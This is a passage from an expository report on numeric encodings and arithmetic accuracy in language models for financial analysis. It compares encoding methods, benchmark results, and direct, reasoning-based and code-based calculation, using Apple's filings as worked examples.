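The pairs do not record a sign. With the five periods above, −321 has the same code as 99,679, so a model needs another way to recognize Apple's nonoperating loss. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes an encoder that adds two vectors to the Fourier part, one for the sign and one for the rough size, computed from log10(|x| + 1).

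Zhou and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic alone. On sums of six-digit decimals, a FoNE model with about 38 million parameters reached 99% accuracy after 6,400 training examples, while models with ordinary tokens needed 64 times as many. In a second comparison, FoNE scored 100% on decimal addition, compared with 99.85% for single-digit tokens, 97.94% for an ordinary tokenizer and 0.44% for xVal, whose rounded output rarely matches the exact answer. On multiplication, FoNE scored 98.56%, single-digit tokens 81.21%, the ordinary tokenizer 8.05% and xVal 0%. FoNE also uses fewer tokens than single-digit tokenization. In a collection of Wikipedia tables, the numbers in an average table took 149 tokens with FoNE and 330 as single digits.

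### Why angles add easily and multiply badly

As the earlier example with 29,915 and 24,932 showed, a network can add two numbers by combining their cosines and sines. If each pair counts as one complex number, the rule for the whole code is

F(x + y) = F(x) ⊙ F(y)

where F(x) is the list of pairs for x, and ⊙ multiplies each pair by the pair for the same period in the other list. Take Apple's operating expenses, 34,550 + 27,601. The pair for 1,000 gives 151 and loses the carry from 550 + 601. At period 10,000 the angles are 163.8° and 273.636°, which leave 77.436° after a full turn, or 2,151. The carry is already part of this pair, so no pair has to pass it to another.

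The same step applied to 7 and 8 shows why products are harder. At period 10 their angles are 252° and 288°. Multiplying the pairs adds the angles to give 540°, which is 180° after subtracting a full turn and stands for 5, the last digit of 7 + 8 = 15. To get the last digit of 7 × 8 = 56, the network would have to multiply 252° by 8. That gives 2,016°, which is 216° after subtracting five full turns and stands for 6. But the network holds the 8 only as a direction on a circle, so it has to convert that direction back into a quantity before it can multiply by it.

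Decimals make multiplication harder still. At period 10, the numbers 3 and 13 have the same angle, but half of 3 is 1.5 and half of 13 is 6.5, so the units digit of the product depends on the tens digit, which this pair doesn't contain. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, prove the general case. If a network can distinguish P values of a component and there are N possible numbers, each pair of the product depends on at least log N ÷ log P components of each factor. With 1,000 distinguishable values and 15-digit numbers, that is five components. The proof also shows that the network has to do long multiplication, by decoding the angles into digits, multiplying the digits, handling the carries and converting the result back into angles.

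A sinusoidal code for ln x instead of x would bring the shortcut back for multiplication. Because ln(xy) = ln x + ln y, a model could multiply two numbers by multiplying components of their codes. Addition would then lose its shortcut. Kreitner and colleagues tried giving a model both codes and letting it choose between them, but could not get this to work.

Models can still learn to multiply, as FoNE's 98.56% shows, but learning is harder, and increasingly so as the numbers get longer. *Neural Isomorphic Fields* (Sadeghi, Momtazi and Safabakhsh, 2026) instead trained small networks to add and multiply the vectors themselves. These networks were more than 99.7% accurate, even on very long numbers. Inside a language model, they raised accuracy on word problems with numbers of 14 to 20 digits from 12.0% to only 39.7%.

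### BitTokens: the computer's own format

Computers usually store decimals in 64 bits, under a standard called IEEE 754. One bit gives the sign, 11 bits give an exponent field E, and 52 bits give a fraction:

value = (−1)^sign × (1 + fraction) × 2^(E − 1023)

To encode 6.5, we halve it until it lies between 1 and 2. Two halvings give 1.625, so 6.5 = 1.625 × 2^2. The exponent field is 1023 + 2 = 1025, which is 10000000001 in binary. The fraction is 0.625, or 1/2 + 1/8, so its bits are 101 followed by 49 zeros. The sign bit is 0.

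Kreitner and colleagues' method, BitTokens, stores each bit of the number as −1 or 1 in its own position in a vector, then adds that vector to the placeholder's embedding. It also includes the bits of the number's reciprocal (1 ÷ 6.5 for 6.5), because dividing by a number is the same as multiplying by its reciprocal. Without the reciprocal's bits, the division score fell from 0.995 to 0.351 out of 1.

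Multiplication is simpler in this form. To calculate 6.5 × 4, a network adds the exponents and multiplies the leading parts, which gives 1.625 × 2^4 = 26. Most leading parts still need long multiplication, but the network can use the bits without decoding them first, and the product of two bits is 1 only if both are 1. The format keeps at least 15 significant digits, enough for Apple's revenue, which has twelve digits in dollars.

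The number head predicts each bit separately, so training can penalize a close answer more than a distant one. In plain binary, 7 is 0111, 8 is 1000 and 3 is 0011. If the right answer is 7, training penalizes 8 more than 3, because 8 has four wrong bits and 3 has one. Kreitner and colleagues found that their models worked despite this. A single wrong bit can still cause a large error. The exponent field of 34,550 is 1038, and flipping its last bit makes 1039, which doubles the number to 69,100.

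### What a good encoding needs

Kreitner and colleagues drew up nine properties that an encoding should have, and judged the three methods as follows.

| Property | Requirement | xVal | FoNE | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token efficiency | One token per number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uniqueness | One code per value, and one value per code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Structure | The code reflects order and distance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
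| Scale | Covers the sizes and precision needed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Normalization | Survives the rescaling of vectors | Only with inputs from −5 to 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Stability | Survives low-precision hardware | No | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity | Changes smoothly with the value | Yes | Yes | Not strictly |
| Robustness | Can be decoded despite noise | Not rated | Yes | Yes |
| Arithmetic | Networks can learn the basic operations | No | Not multiplication | Yes |

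The group that wrote the list also designed BitTokens, so BitTokens can be expected to do well on it. The list leaves out the ability to tell a quantity from a label, which matters in a filing. The 2025 at the head of a column, the 10 in "10-K" and the number of a note are all numerals, but they are labels and shouldn't be added up.

### Which encoding won on which task

To compare the encodings, Kreitner and colleagues trained small models of 117 million parameters from scratch. The models learned several number tasks together with ordinary web text, from 30 million examples per task and up to 10 billion tokens in total. The numbers ranged from tiny fractions to 15-digit integers. The researchers moved from easy problems to hard ones and gave each model extra practice on tasks where it lagged. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers.

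| Task | Ordinary tokenizer | Single digits | xVal | FoNE | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest or smallest in a list | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.1% | 85.9% | 99.9% |
| Finding the right interval | 99.3% | 99.2% | 32.4% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Sorting a list | 92.7% | 95.5% | 0% | 57.4% | 99.8% |
| Addition and subtraction | 92.6% | 96.2% | 0.2% | 76.7% | 97.7% |
| Multiplication | 29.0% | 78.4% | 3.0% | 16.4% | 97.8% |
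| Division | 37.9% | 51.4% | 1.3% | 13.6% | 98.2% |

BitTokens came first on every task, narrowly on most and by a wide margin on multiplication and division. xVal failed almost everywhere, even though the group rescaled xVal's inputs logarithmically to fit the wide range of numbers. The proof predicts FoNE's weakness on multiplication but doesn't explain its trouble with sorting. FoNE also did worse on addition than in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, where each model learned one kind of problem with much shorter numbers.

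The large margin depends on the order of training. Without the easy-to-hard sequence, the multiplication score of BitTokens fell from 0.99 to 0.39, while that of single digits fell from 0.89 to 0.48. The score is roughly the share of leading digits a model gets right. Single digits also led on division. Using the encoding without the training method may therefore give worse results than using plain digits.

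BitTokens models also predicted web text better than the others. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was 49, compared with 64 for single digits. Kreitner and colleagues conclude that the encoding does not harm language. But a BitTokens model trained on text alone reached 28, so learning arithmetic within the same amount of training made the model somewhat worse at text, as it did with every encoding.

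### Why digits did better on averages

Averages, standard deviations and powers were too hard to include in the joint training, so the group trained a separate model for each. On averages, the ordinary tokenizer scored 0.98 and single-digit tokenization 0.97, while BitTokens scored 0.53 and FoNE 0.44. No encoding scored above 0.45 on standard deviations or powers.

The likely reason is that BitTokens has fewer steps in which to calculate. The test models have six layers, and BitTokens has to produce the complete answer in one pass through them. A model that writes single digits runs through all six layers for each digit, and it can read the digits it has already written when it works out the next one. For example, the average of Apple's last three research budgets is (29,915 + 31,370 + 34,550) ÷ 3 = 31,945, and writing this five-digit answer one digit at a time takes 30 layers in total.

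BitTokens' errors support this explanation. It did well on lists such as 5231.41, 5231.67 and 5231.92, whose numbers begin with the same digits, so only the small differences need averaging. Its accuracy dropped sharply on lists such as 0.0041, 52.31 and 8417.9, where the spread is larger than the average. Apple's three budgets lie well within the easier range. Kreitner and colleagues suggest that intermediate steps might help BitTokens with harder lists, but they did not test this.

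The BitTokens experiments also did not include any large model. It is unknown whether BitTokens would help a model with billions of parameters, whether such a model would still memorize figures as well as it does now, or how well the encoding would work on word problems. A working system would also have to decide how many decimals to print, since 7.5 and 7.50 have the same bits.

The group's published search pattern for finding numerals in text has no rule for commas, so it would split the 133,050 in Apple's table into three numbers, 133, 0 and 50. It also accepts only a hyphen as a minus sign, so it would turn the loss of (321) into a positive 321. Both problems are easy to fix, but a company would have to fix them before using the method on filings.

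### Marking each digit's place

Another approach leaves the digits as separate tokens and makes their place value easier to find. Abacus embeddings, which McLeish and colleagues introduced in 2024, add a vector to each digit that encodes its position within its numeral, counted from the start. This position determines the place value only if the numeral is written in reverse, so that the first digit is always the units digit. In the usual order, a digit's place value depends on how many digits follow it.

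Reversing the digits also helps with carries, because the model works out each carry before it needs it, unlike in the normal order. For example, 34550 + 27601 becomes 05543 + 10672. The model writes 0 + 1 = 1, then 5 + 0 = 5. Then 5 + 6 = 11, so it writes 1 and carries 1. Then 4 + 7 + 1 = 12, so it writes 2 and carries 1. Finally, 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The result, 15126, is 62151 backwards.

Zhou and colleagues combined the two ideas by giving each digit in an Abacus model its FoNE vector. They trained the models on sums of up to 10 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 50 digits. The combination beat Abacus alone in every training run shown. However, digit-position methods save no tokens, and they need a tokenizer that splits numerals into single digits and a model that has learned the position vectors.

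### Adding number vectors to a trained model

*LUNA* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the earliest method here, was designed for existing models, which helps because few people can train a language model from scratch. It adds a plug-in to RoBERTa and BERT, which read text but do not generate it. A small network reads each numeral character by character and produces a single vector for it. This vector can replace the numeral's tokens or be added after them, and adding it worked much better. The researchers then trained the model further on tables and text, partly to predict the sign and logarithm of hidden numbers. They also trained it to stay close to a slowly changing copy of itself so that it would not forget what it knew.

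LUNA was tested on TAT-QA, a set of about 16,500 questions on tables and text from real financial reports. RoBERTa with LUNA answered 59.6% of questions exactly, compared with 50.2% for the official baseline. On a separate score for numbers, it reached 63.3%, compared with 38.4% for the baseline. LUNA had also trained on unlabelled tables and text from the same collection, so the number vectors may not account for the whole gain.

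Jeon and Hwang (2026), in *ANI*, bring the idea to current models. They add a FoNE vector, e, to the hidden state, h, of a numeral's last token, but only if a switch, α, is on:

new h = h + α × e

A small network uses the context to set α to 0 or 1, which determines whether a number's vector is added. In "Room 505 has a capacity of 10", it should add the vector for the quantity 10 but not the one for the label 505. In Qwen3-8B this happens at layer 24, where a probe could best tell labels from quantities. Without this switch, accuracy on MATH, a set of difficult maths problems, fell to 8.6%.

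The table gives the accuracy of five models on MATH before training, after ordinary fine-tuning, and after fine-tuning with xVal or ANI.

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | With xVal | With ANI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.0% | 48.2% | 47.2% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3% | 55.2% | 58.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.0% | 62.5% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 26.4% | 21.2% | 27.2% |
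| Mistral-7B | 11.4% | 16.6% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

Jeon and Hwang highlight a 9.5-point gain on Qwen3-8B, but ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 5.9 of those points. On the other models, ANI scored 0.6 to 1.3 points above ordinary fine-tuning, or 1.6 points below it. On Qwen3-8B, xVal did almost as well as ANI even though it can't represent a six-digit number exactly, and plain FoNE, at 55.1%, did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Precise number vectors therefore can't be the main source of the gains on MATH. This fits Fu and colleagues' finding that pretrained models already recover much of a numeral's value from its tokens.

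ANI helped most clearly on long numbers. On 12-digit arithmetic, Qwen3-8B got 0% of answers right before training, 50% after ordinary fine-tuning and 82% with ANI. At eight digits, ordinary fine-tuning did better, scoring 73% against 67% with ANI. Each figure comes from only 100 problems. The 12-digit result is also hard to explain, since the encoder Jeon and Hwang describe covers only ten digits before the decimal point.

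Replacing numerals with vectors did little damage to a model's general knowledge in their own tests, although they argue that the damage is severe. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen3-8B scored 72.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, 72.3% with FoNE, 72.5% with xVal and 72.7% with ANI.

### Number embeddings in finance and in large models

There is little evidence from finance. LUNA's test on TAT-QA is the most direct, and it used a model that can't write an answer in its own words. NFinBERT, a "number-aware" version of BERT for company disclosures, dates from 2021 and is of the same generation. More recently, Jeon and Hwang tried their switch on FiNER-139, a collection of figures from filings with XBRL tags. The switch is meant to skip numerals that serve as labels, such as maturity dates. It did so with a precision of 75.8%, so if the term has its usual meaning, about a quarter of the numerals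 it skipped were quantities. They did not test whether the model then answered questions about the filings correctly. Nobody seems to have published a test of xVal, FoNE or BitTokens on company accounts.

Number vectors would also not fix most errors in this field, since Guan and colleagues traced very few wrong answers to arithmetic or signs. A figure's vector doesn't reflect the scale given in the table heading, and an exact value doesn't help if the model takes the figure from the wrong year.

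No developer of a large production model has said publicly that it uses a number embedding. The eight leading models that Kreitner and colleagues tested on arithmetic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, all read numerals as single digits or groups of digits. Those models date from 2025, and companies publish little about how newer ones work internally.

### What to choose

Someone who uses a model through a chat window or a programming interface can't change its embeddings, but they can change how they write the numerals, for example by keeping the commas in a table. The short test in the previous section shows whether a change helps. More elaborate formats can make results worse. Jeon and Hwang fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with NumeroLogic, which puts the number of digits in front of each numeral, and the model then solved 43% of school word problems, compared with 88% after ordinary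 fine-tuning.

With an open model, ordinary fine-tuning on examples from the task is the sensible first step, since it brought most of the improvement in Jeon and Hwang's experiments. If the fine-tuned model still fails on long numerals, a vector with a switch is worth trying, and the fair comparison is with the fine-tuned model, not the original.

A team that trains its own small model, say on millions of payments or ledger entries, can choose how to encode numbers. xVal suits forecasts of smooth quantities, where a near miss is acceptable. For exact multiplication or division in a single step, BitTokens has the best results so far, provided the team also copies the order of training. Single digits use more tokens, but they need no number head, did better on averages and came second on multiplication and division, so they are the baseline that any new encoding should beat.

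## Choosing how the model calculates: direct answer, written reasoning or code

Most users can't change how a model reads numerals, but they can influence whether it answers directly, writes out its reasoning first, or writes a program for a computer to run. This choice affects accuracy, cost and whether anyone can later trace where a figure came from.

### One growth rate, three routes

Apple's revenue rose from 391,035 in fiscal 2024 to 416,161 in fiscal 2025, so it grew by 416,161 ÷ 391,035 − 1 = 6.43%.

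To answer directly, the model has to choose the "6" in a single pass through its layers. It then writes the decimal point and the remaining digits, one pass per token. Each pass can use the digits already written, but no intermediate result, such as the difference of 25,126, appears in the text. A typical failure is a number of the right size with wrong digits, such as 6.34%, and a reader can't find the mistake from the answer alone.

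With written reasoning, the model can first subtract to get 25,126 and then build up the percentage one digit at a time. Since 6% of 391,035 is 23,462.1, that leaves 1,663.9. Another 0.4% is 1,564.14, which leaves 99.76. A further 0.02% leaves 21.55, and 0.005% more leaves 2.00, which is about 0.0005%. The pieces add up to 6.4255%, or 6.43%. Each step is easy, but an error in one affects the final answer. If the model swaps two digits and writes 25,216, it gets 6.45% even when every later step is correct. Rounding too early also causes errors. If the model instead divides the larger figure by the smaller, it gets 1.06426, and rounding that to 1.06 before subtracting 1 gives 6%.

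With code execution, the model writes something like this:

```
revenue_2024 = 391035
revenue_2025 = 416161
growth = revenue_2025 / revenue_2024 - 1
print(round(100 * growth, 2))
```

The computer returns 6.43, and the model copies it into its answer. The computer does the division correctly, so any mistake must come from what the model typed into the program or how it reported the output. For example, if the model leaves out the multiplication by 100, the program rounds 0.0643 to 0.06, which the model may report as 0.06%.

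### Eight models without a calculator

Kreitner and colleagues, who designed the BitTokens encoding, also tested how well eight leading models of 2025 calculate unaided, using a sample of 500 problems for each of nine tasks. Three tasks involved comparing numbers (finding the largest or smallest in a list, picking the right interval and sorting), and the other six covered addition and subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, averages and standard deviations. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits, and the prompts forbade calculators and code. They tested five of the models twice, once with long reasoning and once with little or none. They could not rule out hidden tools in the closed models, so they treat those models' results as an upper bound.

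An exact match is a harsh test on 15 digits, so the group also scored how close each answer came. For an answer a and a correct value c,

score = −log10( |a − c| ÷ (|a| + |c|) ) ÷ 15, up to a maximum of 1

The logarithm turns the relative error into a count of correct leading digits, and dividing by 15 turns that count into a share. Apple's growth rate is 6.42551…%, and an analyst would readily accept an answer of 6.43%. That answer is off by 0.0045 percentage points, which is 0.00035 times the sum of the two values. The logarithm of 0.00035 is −3.46, so the score is 3.46 ÷ 15, or 23%.

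The table shows the range across the seven model settings with little or no reasoning, followed by GPT-5 with high reasoning.

| Task | Score, little or no reasoning | In leading digits | Exact answers | GPT-5, high reasoning: exact answers | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 79–100% | 11.9–14.9 | 50–82% | 98.4% | 3,779 |
| Averages | 58–82% | 8.7–12.3 | 33–56% | 73.8% | 3,613 |
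| Division | 30–51% | 4.4–7.7 | 7–22% | 91.4% | 16,165 |
| Multiplication | 31–45% | 4.6–6.7 | 14–23% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Powers | 19–26% | 2.9–3.8 | 2–3% | 46.8% | 28,086 |
| Standard deviation | 12–17% | 1.8–2.5 | 2–4% | 34.4% | 19,709 |

Models made few errors in comparing and sorting numbers. Every model with long reasoning got at least 99% right on all three comparison tasks, but without it some did worse at choosing the right interval, with the lowest scoring 76%. Addition was also nearly perfect by the score Kreitner and colleagues use, but without long reasoning even the best model got at least one digit wrong in 18% of the sums.

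No model scored above 60% on multiplication, division, powers and standard deviation without long reasoning. Kreitner and colleagues say that models needed 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation to do better, but the range in their data is wider. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used an average of 1,820 tokens on multiplication and scored 96%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash used 13,698 and scored 45%. Long reasoning helps, but the number of tokens is a poor predictor of accuracy.

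### How many digits finance needs

The largest figures in Apple's income statement have six digits, and analysts usually quote ratios to three or four. Six correct digits score 40%, and four score 27%. Judged by the precision these figures need, the models look much better at multiplication and division, where most averaged four to seven correct digits without long reasoning. Their results for powers and standard deviations still fall short, which matters for compound growth and measures of volatility.

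These averages overstate how many digits the models usually get right, however, because every exact answer counts as 100%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 31% on multiplication, which suggests 4.6 correct digits per answer, but 14% of its answers were exact. The rest averaged about 19%, or three digits. Calculating a growth rate also loses digits. A quotient of 1.064 is correct to four digits, but subtracting 1 leaves 6.4%, which has only two. To report 6.43%, the model needs a quotient of 1.0643.

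The test was also much harder than ordinary accounting, since few ratios involve 15-digit numbers. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on growth rates, margins, earnings per share and similar figures. GPT-5, again with minimal reasoning, got 49 of 50 right, using about 78 tokens per problem. Its one error was an average over three quarters, which it gave as 24.71 instead of 24.05. The marking was lenient, accepting any answer within 0.1 or 1% of the correct value, so 6.5% for Apple's growth would have passed.

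Small models did far worse. Ministral 3 8B got 72 of 100 problems right, and Mistral-7B got 29. Mistral-7B failed every question on quarterly growth, annual growth and gross margin. It reported a fall of 9.44% as a rise of 6.83%, a plausible-looking error. Whenever Ministral got a change wrong, it had dropped the minus sign.

Direct arithmetic in leading models has also improved since 2025. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026), GPT-5.2 got 33.2% of four-digit multiplications right without any working, while the later GPT-5.5 got 98.5%.

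### What a wrong product looks like

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications, from one-digit by one-digit up to three-digit by four-digit. The models got between 25% and 61% right. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so a reader checking whether a figure looks plausible would miss most of them.

When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit also matched the correct one in being odd or even 93% of the time, compared with 44% for random guessing. An 8 became a 6 or a 4, but seldom a 7. This fits research showing that number embeddings contain waves of period 2, which separate odd numbers from even ones. In the two highest columns, most wrong digits were off by one, which suggests a mishandled carry. The odd-even pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models,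 so it may reflect how Qwen is built more than how language models work in general.

### More reasoning costs more and can hurt

In Ni's results for Gemini 3, discussed earlier, switching from minimal to high reasoning raised the share of exact answers on long numerals from 63.4% to 85.0% but lowered it on ordinary ones from 92.5% to 86.4%. The average request used 293 tokens with minimal reasoning and 6,247 with high, about 21 times as many. For long numerals, that is roughly 27,600 extra tokens for each additional right answer.

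On long numerals, written reasoning raised accuracy by 29 percentage points on calculating tasks and by 9 on reading tasks such as comparing numbers and converting formats. A plausible reason is that written steps let the model record a carry but cannot change how the tokenizer splits the numeral. Ni attributes the loss on ordinary numerals to "overthinking", where extra steps introduce errors into sums the model could already do.

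The result comes from a single model, Gemini. It wrote 169 tokens of visible output per question with minimal reasoning, against 38 with high reasoning, so at the minimal setting it was probably including some short working in its answers. If so, Ni compared brief working with very long working and did not test direct answers, and brief working was enough for ordinary numerals.

### Letting a program do the sum

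Before reasoning models existed, researchers proposed having ordinary software do the arithmetic. In 2023, Gao and colleagues published PAL (program-aided language models), and Chen and colleagues published Program of Thoughts. In both methods, the model writes its solution to a word problem as a short program, and a Python interpreter runs it to get the answer. Many current chatbots can write and run code when a question calls for it.

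Even a plain calculator helps a small model a great deal. *BankMathBench* (2026) fine-tuned a model of 1.5 billion parameters on banking problems and had it put each formula between special markers, so that a calculator could work out the formula and insert the result. The model answered 77.8% of English questions correctly, compared with 58.5% after the same training without the calculator. GPT-4o, a far larger model, scored 67.8% with neither the training nor the calculator.

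In *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared all three methods by asking models for 14 financial measures from 95 annual reports of Chinese liquor companies. The table shows the share of correct answers for two of the four models they tested.

| Measure | Qwen3-235B: direct | Reasoning | Code | GPT-OSS-120B: direct | Reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow (copied) | 89.5% | 92.6% | 90.5% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
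| Revenue growth | 88.4% | 89.5% | 87.4% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Gross margin | 81.1% | 89.5% | 89.5% | 92.6% | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| Quick ratio | 13.7% | 49.5% | 81.1% | 57.9% | 55.8% | 40.0% |
| Days to collect receivables | 5.3% | 35.8% | 67.4% | 37.9% | 37.9% | 68.4% |
| Days to sell inventory | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 2.1% | 4.2% | 25.3% |
| Average of all 14 | 45.6% | 59.7% | 67.3% | 65.7% | 67.6% | 72.6% |

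The method of calculation made no real difference for revenue growth, the measure in the Apple example. Each percentage covers 95 reports, so the gap between 89.5% and 87.4% is two reports. Neither model scored above 92.6% even when it only had to copy a number, so the remaining errors probably come from the scanned documents or the reference answers, which code can't fix.

Code helped most on measures that combine several figures, such as the number of days a company takes to collect its bills. To calculate that, the model has to average two years' receivables, divide revenue by the average and divide 365 by the result. The gain didn't come only from better arithmetic. When Qwen3-235B answered directly, it often left out the inventory subtraction in the quick ratio, which is current assets minus inventory, divided by current liabilities. Zhao and colleagues' code route first makes the model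 list its figures and formulas, and it allows up to three attempts if the program fails. Those steps may account for part of the gain, but GPT-OSS-120B did worse on the quick ratio with code.

Code can reduce accuracy on simple lookups. Qwen3-32B copied operating cash flow correctly from 92.6% of reports with written reasoning but only 68.4% with code. Outside finance, in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Quantum Mechanics* (2026), Python raised accuracy on numerical physics problems only from 42.2% to 46.7% and used three times as many tokens. The models did worse on some problems because they wrote programs with a faulty numerical method where a written derivation would have been safer.

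*FinDeepIndicator* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on stronger models. It tested how well agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Max and Gemini 3 Flash could produce financial measures using web search and a Python tool. Even the best agent got only about 40% of final answers right. When the researchers supplied the formula and the raw data, accuracy on company accounts and economic statistics generally exceeded 80% and often came close to 100%. With the right inputs, these models can usually write a program that does the calculation correctly.

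Questions about measures based on share prices remained hard even with the data supplied, particularly the more complicated ones. They require the program to move a window of days along a price history, and starting the window a day late produces a wrong but believable number.

### Are tools a crutch?

Kreitner and colleagues call both tools and long reasoning "crutches". They argue that to use a tool, a model has to recognize that it needs a calculation, set it up correctly and wait for the result, and it can make mistakes or lose time at each step. A model that uses a tool for every calculation also can't use the results inside its own layers, where it might combine dozens of quantities before writing anything. Long reasoning keeps the calculation inside the model but uses up its limited context window. They would rather improve the model's own arithmetic, starting with how it encodes numbers.

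Some evidence suggests that poor arithmetic is a matter of training. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?* describes a two-layer model that failed completely at multiplication under standard training. When researchers added a training signal that made it predict the running sums, the partial totals carried from one digit to the next, it reached 99% accuracy without writing any steps. GPT-5.5's score of 98.5% on four-digit products also suggests that the limits of 2025 were not permanent.

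An accuracy of 98.5% isn't good enough for accounts when code can give exact answers so quickly. In Rajpurohit and colleagues' tests, Python took 0.0007 milliseconds per calculation and GPT-5 took 1.3 seconds, though the comparison leaves out the time a model takes to write a program. That time can be spread over many calculations. Apple's income statement has 11 lines and three years, which makes 22 growth rates, and one short loop calculates them all. Reasoning through them would take more than 350,000 tokens at GPT-5's average of 16,165 per division, although shorter numerals would need fewer.

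A program also records the inputs and the formula, and anyone can run it again and get the same result. A direct answer includes no steps to inspect. Written reasoning does, but companies often show users only a summary of it, and the steps may differ on a second run.

The case for code is much stronger for any figure that someone will record or reuse. A model's built-in number sense is still useful, because a program can print an implausible 621,510 for Apple's operating expenses just as easily as the correct 62,151. Kreitner and colleagues say that better encodings and long reasoning can be combined.

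### Errors that code cannot remove

Ni observes that a model using a tool must still read the numbers properly, but at an earlier step. The computer runs each line below without an error.

| Mistake | What the program calculates | Result | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from 2023 instead of 2024 | 416161 / 383285 − 1 | 8.58% | 6.43% |
| Later year as the base | (416161 − 391035) / 416161 | 6.04% | 6.43% |
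| Net income in millions, shares in thousands | 112010 / 14948500 | $0.0075 | $7.49 |
| Loss copied with its parentheses | 133050 + (321) | 133,371 | 132,729 |

Python treats the parentheses in (321) as grouping and evaluates it as 321, which turns Apple's nonoperating loss into income. This mistake is easy to miss because the program still runs. The comma in 391,035 causes less trouble because Python stops with an error message. The model can read the message and try again, but retrying only helps with errors that Python detects.

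An answer can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right, as happened with Rajpurohit and colleagues' assistant. On 6 November 2026 they asked it how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter. It reported revenue of $7.10 billion, up 7.6%. Python had calculated the growth correctly, but the figures came from a sample file about AMD, a rival chipmaker, that the developers had left in the system. The assistant's checker approved the answer because every number matched a calculation.

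Calculation accounts for a small share of errors once code is available. Yang and colleagues examined 300 failures by agents with Python and found that the first mistake was in the data in 87.7% of cases, in the formula in 8.6% and in the calculation in 2.7%. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) traced 38.8% of errors to arithmetic in its basic system, which did not yet use code. The two tests used different questions, so the difference doesn't show exactly how much code reduces arithmetic errors. Choosing the right formula is a separate problem. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) sorted 50 wrong answers about card agreements and attributed 35 to a wrong formula or rule, such as charging interest on a fixed fee.

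### Which route to use

Some systems choose the method automatically. The financial question-answering system in *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses a small classifier that judges how complex each question is and picks written reasoning or code. A classifier adds another possible source of error, and a fixed rule is simpler and easier to defend. Rajpurohit and colleagues' router, which decides whether a question needs calculations, filing text or a live share price, classified 85% of 60 mixed questions correctly. It sent all 100 plain calculation questions to the part of the system that calculates, so those seem easier to recognize.

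| Task | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copying one figure from a table | Direct answer | There is nothing to calculate, and code can make smaller models worse |
| A rough estimate that nobody will reuse | Direct answer or brief reasoning, with a leading model | Two or three correct digits are enough |
| Deciding which period or formula a question means | Written reasoning | The decision is about words, and a reader can check it |
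| Any figure that goes into a spreadsheet, a report or another calculation | Code | The result is exact and repeatable |
| Powers, compound growth and standard deviations | Code | Models are weakest at these unaided |
| Dozens of similar figures | One program for all of them | The cost hardly rises with the number of figures |
| A calculation where code isn't available | Written reasoning, then a check in a spreadsheet | Long reasoning helps, but exactness still needs a computer |

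Many questions need written reasoning first and then code. For "How fast did Apple grow in 2025?", the model should first state that it will compare fiscal 2025 revenue with fiscal 2024 revenue, then write the program. If someone may have to defend the figure later, the file that contains it should also include the program and the page and row of each input.

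## Getting the right figures out of a financial document

Most of the failures that Yang and colleagues examined began with the data, before any calculation. Suppose a system has to answer "What did Apple spend on research in fiscal 2025?" It usually converts the filing to text, splits the text into passages, searches for those that match the question and gives them to a language model, which copies out the figure. To be usable, the figure "34,550" needs its concept (research and development expense), period (29 September 2024 to 27 September 2025), unit (US dollars), scale (millions) and sign. Each step can lose any of these details.

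### Turning pages into text

A PDF usually stores characters and their positions, but not which ones share a row or column, and a scan is only an image. A parser, the program that converts the page to text, has to rebuild the table. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) notes that if the parser puts a value under the wrong column heading, the table still looks well formed but leads to a wrong answer.

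The best current models read tables well. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested parsers and general models on 4,317 document pages. On tables, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.1 out of 100 and Gemini 4 scored 92.8. LlamaParse, a specialized parser, came first with 94.6, but the researchers work for the company that sells it, so its half-point lead means little.

A parser can score highly and still make a serious error. Apple's income statement has 33 figures, so a parser that gets one wrong still gets 97% right. Doulcet and colleagues therefore take off at least ten points for any mistake that could mislead a reader, such as a changed amount or swapped column headings. On one page, a parser from the French company Mistral invented a table of percentages. Its output scored 98.6 on an older measure and 58.7 on the new one. The scores above are averages, so they don't show how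 many pages contain a wrong figure.

Parsers can also damage the numerals. Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, converted the 780-page accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat from PDF to text. In a list of loans, the converter put the digits of an interest rate in one cell and the decimal point in the cell below, so 11.00% became 1100. Errors of this size affected only 11 rows, or 0.09% of those with numbers. But a system that finds one of these rows and copies it accurately will still give the wrong number.

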